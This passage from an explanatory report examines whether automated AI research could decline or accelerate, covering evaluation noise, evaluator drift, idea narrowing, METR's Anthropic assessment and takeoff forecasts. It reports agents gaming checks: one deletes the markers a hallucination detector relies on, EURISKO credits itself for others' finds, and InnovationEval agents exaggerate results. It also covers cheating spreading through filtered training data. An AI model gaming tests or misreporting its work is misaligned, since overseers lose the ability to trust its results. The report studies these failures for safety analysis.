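This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale. But the starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain may have come from fixing the format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

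None of these systems got worse over its main run, but those runs lasted at most about 100 rounds, and the language models stayed fixed throughout. Longer loops with less careful tests could still fail in several ways that resemble model collapse.

### False gains

A research loop selects changes by their scores, which contain noise. If 100 changes have no effect and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the best of them will appear to improve the score by about 2.5 points on average. Lucky timings in the speed contests and the repeated runs in InnovationEval inflated results this way.

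A loop can also record a series of improvements by luck. Suppose a system scores one agent and then 99 rewrites that are exactly as good, so their scores differ only by chance, and it accepts each rewrite that sets a new record. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted rewrites is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, and two and four in two further runs. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore weak evidence of progress, and the results on unseen benchmarks are much stronger evidence.

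Accepting a false gain can stall later work. If a useless change scores 2.5 points by luck and the system keeps that score as its record, a later change truly worth one point has only a 7 percent chance of beating it.

False gains can also cause real decline when most changes are harmful. Suppose that rewrites lower an agent's true performance by one point on average, with a standard deviation of half a point, and that measurement noise is still one point. The best-scoring of 100 rewrites will seem to gain 1.8 points but lose about 0.4. A system that accepted the best-scoring rewrite in every round would get steadily worse while recording a gain each time.

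*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) measured how often a system accepts false gains in a simple test. A program for calculating integrals had seven possible settings. In each round, the system compared the current setting with another on eight randomly drawn problems and switched if the new one did better. In 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs, each lasting 40 rounds, the system accepted at least one change that brought no real improvement. This figure includes harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

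Wu and colleagues propose freezing the apparent winner and testing it again on fresh data. The second test has no bias toward lucky candidates, because its data weren't used to choose the winner. To limit mistakes over a long run, they cap the false-acceptance probability of the kth test at δ/(k(k+1)). These caps add up to no more than δ however many tests the system runs. If δ is 5 percent, the cap is 2.5 percent for the first test and 0.045 percent for the tenth.

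The drawback is cost. If d is the true gain, α the allowed chance of a false acceptance and β the chance of missing a real gain, then one simple version of the test works with

n > (2/d²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

paired comparisons. With α at 2.5 percent and β at 10 percent, confirming a gain of two percentage points takes about 59,000 comparisons. Confirming a gain of one point takes about 236,000. Other tests may need fewer, but the cost typically quadruples when the gain halves, so a loop that finds smaller and smaller improvements has to spend more to recognize each one.

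Models trained repeatedly to imitate the unchecked outputs of earlier models produce less varied outputs over time, even if every step goes as planned. Automated research can also accept false improvements when it tests changes too little, but retesting the changes that seem to work can avoid most of these errors.

### A drifting target

Retesting does not help when a score is precise but measures the wrong thing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes made up commands and results instead of using its tools. The agent's code logged markers whenever it really used a tool, and their detector flagged tool use as made up if the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text.

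One agent got a perfect score after only two edits by removing the markers, which it had been instructed not to change. The fault remained, but the detector no longer registered it. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67 out of 2. The system had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

This problem is much older than language models. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving systems, describes EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981 to invent and rate its own rules of thumb. One rule got a nearly perfect rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful.

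Optimizing for a fixed score can also leave other abilities underdeveloped, even without cheating. When the Darwin Gödel Machine used only the Python tasks from Polyglot, the resulting agent was slightly better at Python than one developed on all the languages, but worse at the other languages. It still did much better in those languages than the original agent.

Letting the system change its own evaluator is riskier. In AIDE², one task's scoring script failed completely whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. That change was harmless, but an agent with the same access could make a test easier. Huxiu reports that in meta-rewarding, where a model learns to judge its own judgments, the judge gradually came to favor high scores.

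If a system can revise its evaluator and nothing outside the system limits the revisions, the evaluator can end up giving high scores to whatever the system already does. This is the closest parallel to model collapse, because the standard can drift a little in each round without being corrected.

Developers can prevent this by keeping the evaluator outside the code that the system may edit, which Wu and colleagues make a condition of their guarantee. Any change to the evaluator then needs its own justification. But an evaluator that never changes eventually stops being useful, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of open-ended improvement, so long-running research cannot avoid the problem entirely.

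### Loss of variety

Language models tend to produce similar ideas, even when they come from different companies. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models. Most described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver.

Automated research can produce the same ideas repeatedly. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that a language model generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. A lab that ran ten times as many copies of such a model would get far fewer than ten times as many distinct ideas. Newer models may do better than the 2024 model used in the study.

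AI may also narrow what human scientists study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower. The study is observational, and AI may not have caused all of the narrowing, because scientists may have used it mainly in fields that already had plenty of data. Most of the AI in the study also predates language models that write research proposals.

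Even if its models propose many different ideas, a research loop can lose variety by keeping only its best version and discarding every other approach, including some that would have led further. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench had ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. In *Hyperagents*, a version without an archive of earlier versions scored 0.116 on a robot-training test, compared with 0.372 for the full system.

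Automated searches can produce agents that preserve variety in their solutions. AIDE²'s starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, and in one test almost all of its solutions descended from a single draft. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, including cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it also develops the best solution so far under a different strategy.

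Another approach is to judge an agent by its descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how productive each agent's whole line of descendants will be and uses the estimate to choose which agents to develop. The system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents with less computing time.

Any search that keeps only the best programs loses some variety. But unlike the rare cases that a model forgets, rejected programs are easy to save, because storage is cheap and copies are exact. An archive still cannot contain ideas that no agent proposed. If every agent uses similar language models, new kinds of ideas have to come from elsewhere, such as people, experiments or random changes to the code. Without these sources, progress will probably level off rather than reverse, because the best design found so far does not get worse.

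### A polluted record

Research agents, like human researchers, build on earlier papers, code and notes, and can inherit the mistakes in them. Suppose each new finding relies on one earlier finding, inherits any mistake in it, and has a 5 percent chance of adding its own. With no checking, 40 percent of findings are faulty after ten steps, and the share keeps rising toward 100 percent. If reviewers catch and correct half of all faulty findings before anyone uses them, the share levels off at just under 5 percent. If they catch only one in ten, it levels off at 31 percent.

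In this simple model, much as in data recursion, errors accumulate without checks but stay bounded with them. The model exaggerates the danger for experimental work. If an agent reads a false claim that a training method helps and then tries the method, the experiment will often reveal the error. The claim wastes time and compute but doesn't make the current best model worse. Claims that nobody retests, such as reports that an approach failed, can mislead for longer.

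There are early signs of pollution. In January 2026, the company GPTZero reported at least 100 invented citations in about 50 of the nearly 5,000 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. An invented citation shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked the reference, though the paper's result may still be correct. The agents in InnovationEval exaggerated their results and left out how they had obtained them, which is a more direct reason for concern. No study has yet shown that papers like these make later AI research worse.

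An agent can also damage its own notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that kept a file of lessons from its work and had a language model rewrite the whole file as it learned more. At one point the file held 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had achieved without notes.

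This is related to model collapse, since a model repeatedly reproduced its own text and lost information. The agent avoided this loss when it added and edited separate entries instead of rewriting everything. The equivalent for shared research is to keep the original code, data and logs, including those from failed attempts, so that others can rerun an experiment instead of trusting a summary. Pollution accumulates when people and agents stop checking, which automated research does not require them to do.

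### Where the two routes join

Automated research and data recursion combine when a research agent chooses the next model's training data. Srikanth and colleagues list recent systems that generate training data, select text for a model's first stage of training, or use a finished model to improve how its successor is trained. A good outside test can make such a loop productive, but mistakes in the research enter a model's weights, and they are harder to remove from weights than from code.

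*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. The researchers then test the updated model with questions about the passage, and reinforcement learning favors the kinds of notes that led to better answers. After two rounds, accuracy was 47.0 percent, compared with 32.7 percent without any study. But when a model studied many passages in a row, it increasingly forgot the earlier ones.

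The routes also meet when developers train a model on the records of earlier agents, including their code, logs and reports. Developers naturally prefer records of successful work, which is a problem if some of the successes are fake. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 percent of its attempts. Honest attempts pass the test 30 percent of the time, and cheating attempts pass 90 percent of the time. Each new model trains on the passing attempts and copies their mixture of honesty and cheating. By the filtering rule, the odds of cheating triple in each generation:

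| Generation | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36% | 27% |
| 2 | 25% | 45% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 7.5% |

The measured success rate doubles while real success falls by almost three quarters. This decline is faster than the sampling losses in model collapse because the test passes cheating attempts more often than honest ones. A better test would reverse the decline. For example, if a private test passed 10 percent of cheating attempts and 30 percent of honest ones, the odds of cheating would fall to a third of their previous value in each generation.

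Filtering out visibly bad records may not stop bad traits from passing between models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, which the data never mentioned. This happened only when both models started from the same or a closely matched base model, as successive models in one line might. A tendency to cheat could therefore spread through records that contain no cheating, although the effect would probably be weaker if much of the training data came from elsewhere.

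### When independent evaluation is scarce

Good independent evaluation prevents or limits the decline in all of these cases except the narrowing of ideas. The pessimistic argument is that such evaluation becomes scarcer as research becomes more open-ended. An agent can time a kernel in seconds, but finding out whether a new training method works for large models may take weeks and a large share of a lab's chips. It may take years to learn whether a new research direction was worth pursuing. A loop that needs thousands of evaluations can get them for kernels, but for research directions it would have to rely on faster, less reliable measures.

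Those substitutes tend to be less independent. The agents in *Hyperagents* used human reviewers' past decisions to learn to predict whether conferences would accept papers. Their accuracy on new papers rose to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for an existing AI reviewer. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that this task has no objective right answer. An agent that predicts reviewers' decisions well may learn their prejudices as well as their good judgment, and past decisions are a poor guide to judging papers in a field that does not exist yet.

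Chen and colleagues find that developers have responded to this problem by relying less on models' evaluations of their own answers. Most new systems that revise their answers use outside checks, such as running code or looking up facts. Chen and colleagues call this change "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". Such checks are least available in open-ended research, where there may be nothing to run or look up that would settle the question.

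Scarce evaluation is more likely to slow a research loop than to send it into lasting decline, provided that developers wait for the slow results and act on them. AI can make evaluation easier, for example by rerunning other people's experiments or turning informal proofs into ones a computer can check. Every new model also eventually gets an outside test when people use it for real work, and if it is worse than its predecessor, its developers can go back to the old one.

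Waiting for firm evidence can be expensive even when every task has a clear score. Srikanth and colleagues ran six 50-step searches for their ignition test and still could not tell which agent was better at improving agents. They consider the additional runs needed to settle the question prohibitively expensive.

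## Diminishing returns and measured acceleration

A research loop that never makes AI worse can still fail to produce a takeoff. Better AI does more research, but each improvement may take more research to find than the last. Progress accelerates only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

### A model of software progress

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do when running it. Let I be all the research effort so far, and suppose that

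S = I^r

When accumulated research (I) doubles, software (S) doubles r times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that I grows at a rate proportional to S.

To double S, the loop has to multiply I by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the software doing the research is twice as good. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

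times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | the same time | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

Capability rises in all three cases, and ten doublings always make the software about a thousand times better. But progress accelerates only when r = 1.5. When r = 0.5, the fifth doubling alone takes 16 years.

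For r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would take less than five years in total, so the formula predicts infinite capability by then. A real loop would hit some limit before then. Ord shows that growth can head toward infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, or the time per loop, shrinks rapidly toward zero. This cannot happen if developers always need at least a month to train and test a new model, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so a takeoff doesn't depend on the formula holding forever.

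### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argue that r may be greater than 1. They start with historical data from researchers at Epoch AI, who compared the growth of research effort in computer vision with the fall in the compute needed to train an image classifier and estimated r at about 1.4. Estimates for other kinds of software varied widely, and the one for a leading chess program was below 1.

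The historical figures need adjusting in both directions. Better algorithms make models more capable as well as cheaper to train, which raises r. But past researchers had more chips for experiments every year, whereas a loop that improves only software has a fixed number of chips, which lowers r. In a follow-up, Davidson and Thomas Houlden put r at the start of full automation between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. The multiplier is 2.8 when r is 0.4 and 0.61 when r is 3.6, so the range includes both a quick slowdown and a rapid takeoff.

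The writer and technologist Ramez Naam argued for a low value of r in *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye* (2014), though not in these terms. He thought that creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard, and that the difficulty might rise with the square of the intelligence or faster. If reaching level S takes S² units of research, r is 0.5, the bottom row of the table. Naam also pointed out that companies such as Intel already resemble superintelligences that improve themselves. Thousands of engineers use powerful computers to design the chips for the next generation of computers, and no intelligence explosion has followed.

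The Intel example shows that a feedback loop can produce steady growth for decades. But better AI software would give a lab more AI researchers, whereas faster chips did not give Intel more engineers. Naam used squares and cubes as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. There is also no agreed unit for measuring a doubling of intelligence, a problem Eth and Davidson partly avoid by measuring efficiency.

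Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has led the training of open language models, makes a more recent skeptical case. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI but part of each gain is lost to friction. Lambert argues that agents mainly automate the narrow, measurable parts of research, that running more of them in parallel brings diminishing returns, and that labs still have to ration chips and agree on what to build. The tests of kernels and research agents in earlier sections support the first two points. Lambert doesn't quantify the losses, so it remains unclear whether they are large enough to prevent acceleration.

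### Chips for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so twice as much AI labor may not produce twice as much research, as it does in the simple model. By one estimate, only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

How much this matters depends on how well labor can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra labor can largely make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, extra labor eventually becomes almost useless. The next table shows how much faster research becomes when labor increases and compute stays fixed, assuming that the two start out equally important:

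| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A small change in σ makes little difference at first but a huge difference as labor keeps growing. With ten times the labor, research is 3.2 times as fast if σ is 1 and 2.8 times as fast if σ is 0.83, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. With much more labor, research speed approaches a ceiling if σ is 0.83 but keeps rising if σ is 1.

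Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how the mix of labor and compute changed as their relative prices changed. Their first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that compute would not be a serious bottleneck. Their second calculation, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, gave −0.10, which is effectively zero because σ cannot be negative. In that case labs need labor and compute in nearly fixed proportions, and AI labor alone would barely speed up research.

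The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are informative. Davidson has argued that they often are, that better algorithms reduce the compute every experiment needs, and that more capable researchers learn more from each one. These are reasonable replies, but agents have not yet shown much skill at this. When agents on MLS-Bench could divide a compute budget between small and large trials, only one of them improved.

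A related objection is that some algorithms help only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, capability can never exceed 100, even if automated research raises A to a million. Better algorithms would raise capability further only once the lab had enough compute to use them.

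### The product of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues combine these questions into one condition. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1 percent. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it, because each step passes on only part of the change, or magnifies it. Progress in algorithms accelerates without outside help if

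(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The first term is the r of the simple model, estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise a lab's total research productivity by 15 percent.

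The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff said in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview that AI had made them about four times as productive. Even if that were true, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 percent per point, compounded.

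Suppose that algorithms become twice as efficient. The next model then gains 4.5 points, which raises research productivity by about 48 percent and eventually makes algorithms another 48 percent more efficient. The following round adds only about 25 percent. The product of the elasticities is about 0.56, which is less than 1, so the loop is not self-sustaining.

A loop of this strength can still more than double the rate of progress while a lab keeps adding people and chips. If those additions alone would improve algorithms by 10 percent a year, the first round of feedback adds 5.6 percentage points, the next adds 3.1, and the total approaches 23 percent. But progress would slow down again if the lab stopped adding people and chips, so a doubling in its rate is not enough to show that a takeoff has begun.

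Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. They also think the return per point has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore think the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future. The value of 1 for r comes from older data. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than before.

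Better AI also brings in revenue, which can buy chips for the training and experiments that produce still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this revenue loop adds to the software loop and could push the total past the threshold even if the software loop alone were too weak. The revenue loop is probably slower, because companies have to build data centers and power supplies.

### Narrow gains and growth spurts

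The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from broad ones, which determine how much AI contributes to the economy. A lab's models might keep improving at writing kernels, tuning training runs and passing checkable tests, but improve much more slowly at work that is hard to score. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate, but capabilities in most other fields might not.

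They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They expect it to reach mathematics and software in general, where answers are easy to check, but not messier work. Narrow progress could also become broad, for example if a system optimizing benchmarks discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

If AI can improve only some parts of training, Amdahl's law limits the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, a period of real acceleration that ends when the part AI cannot improve dominates. A low ceiling on improvement, such as the hardware limit on kernel speed, also ends the acceleration.

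### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure such an acceleration inside a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but used its models for free during the work.

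They measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The original index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It uses a statistical technique called item response theory to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. If scores had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9.

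Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analyzing the data. The choice of analysis matters at least as much, since one option shows almost no acceleration. The figure is lower when the analysis includes other developers' models, and METR offers two possible reasons. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's progress look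 too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the data from public models alone could be described as a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no other change in speed. Anthropic's newer internal models don't fit that description, and including them strengthens the result, raising the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

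METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the figure means 80 percent of the additional speed, AI accounts for 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change.

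Outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80 percent figure. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are close to the quantities that Cunningham and colleagues need for their condition. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind this finding is also missing.

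Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

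### Other explanations for the speed-up

The strongest rival explanation is that Anthropic got the same speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI did, a year later. Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's progress on the public ECI also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were not yet good enough to explain it. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's progress therefore doubled in speed once, which does not mean that the pace at the industry's frontier doubled twice.

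This explanation fits the public data well, including the lower figure for all developers. OpenAI's progress stayed fast after its break without much help from agents, so Anthropic's continued speed is not by itself evidence that AI caused it. The explanation cannot account for evidence that only METR has seen, and METR did allow for other causes in late 2025. But the published graph alone gives little reason to prefer one account to the other.

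Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress became faster but disputes AI's share of the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labor and compute both double, progress doubles too, and labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Taking 55 percent of METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out growth in research compute, because a lab can shift chips to experiments without training larger models. But the argument relies on an incentive, so figures for how much research compute Anthropic used would strengthen it.

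When a lab buys extra chips because its AI has become more useful, those chips are still part of a feedback loop, but a slower, economic one. That distinction affects what METR's result implies about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute, and that this rules out the strictest bottleneck theories. If Tadepalli is right, compute grew as well, so the observation is much weaker evidence of what labor could do alone. Even on his own reading, Davidson thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and the table of σ values showed that a mild bottleneck is almost invisible at first.

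### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) lays out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute, but only algorithmic progress has accelerated. Compute still adds the same amount as before, so algorithms have to make up the difference for total growth to double. They have to improve 2.5 times as fast if compute used to provide a third of the growth, and three times as fast if it provided half. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

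Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments has not accelerated, research speed rises with the square root of labor. Speeding up research by a factor of 2 to 3 then requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. Diminishing returns raise this further, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra's final estimate, described as very uncertain, is about 10 times as much labor, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report from their internal models.

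Such reports are weak evidence. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Other estimates vary widely. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff contribute each day implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

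If Anthropic's reports were accurate, they would suggest a loop close to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Going from a 4-fold to a 12-fold gain triples productivity. By Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, that would be enough if the models had gained about seven ECI points or fewer in between.

Cotra's point about diminishing returns also limits what METR's measurement can establish. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old speed. A takeoff requires the speed to keep rising. Two straight lines can show that progress became faster after October 2025, but not whether it is still getting faster, because each line has a constant slope. Progress that stays at twice its old speed and the first year of a takeoff could produce the same ratio of slopes. Telling them apart would take about another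 year of scores, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of unsolved tasks.

People draw two conclusions from the assessment: that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, and that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson sees strong evidence for the first, because AI is better at the work than he had realized and is improving faster, but only moderate evidence for the second. A moderate rise in capability has recently brought a large rise in research labor, which strengthens one step in the loop. The other steps, from labor to total research effort and from research effort to better models, look only a little stronger.

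### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

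This is good evidence that AI can write most of a lab's code without noticeably accelerating its progress. It is weaker evidence that AI contributed nothing, because if improvements are getting harder to find, a lab needs more research every year to keep its index rising steadily, and AI may have supplied some of that extra research. DeepMind's and Anthropic's indexes measure different things, so their results are hard to compare directly.

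The News International reported, in an interview published on November 29, that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Here the term loosely means AI helping to build its successors. This need not contradict the October report, since AI can be a major cause of progress that is no faster than before. The lab may also have changed between the two reports, a period in which it released several models. Kavukcuoglu's statement includes no rate of progress to compare with the earlier one, so it isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

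Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable available at the time. Public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

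That supports METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also makes a software loop more plausible, because research agents can change algorithms. If compute provides only a small part of the growth, algorithms need to improve only slightly more than twice as fast to double the total, so Cotra's estimate of the extra labor would fall. But Kaplan's account does not establish who found the better algorithms, and people could have found most of them. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with the bottleneck objection. Cunningham and colleagues used public estimates of training compute to relate algorithms to capability, so Kaplan's correction makes their 15 percent threshold less certain.

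### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10. All the forecasters in the update now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

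The forecast's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. It therefore depends on the same uncertain attribution as METR's assessment, so it should not count as separate evidence for a feedback loop. However, it makes a claim that people can test within about a year, whereas the growth models mostly depend on quantities that labs keep private.

Davidson is less confident than the forecasters that progress will keep accelerating, and thinks the evidence leaves the question open. He adds that automating AI research would probably make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop never became self-sustaining, and that society is not ready for that speedup either.
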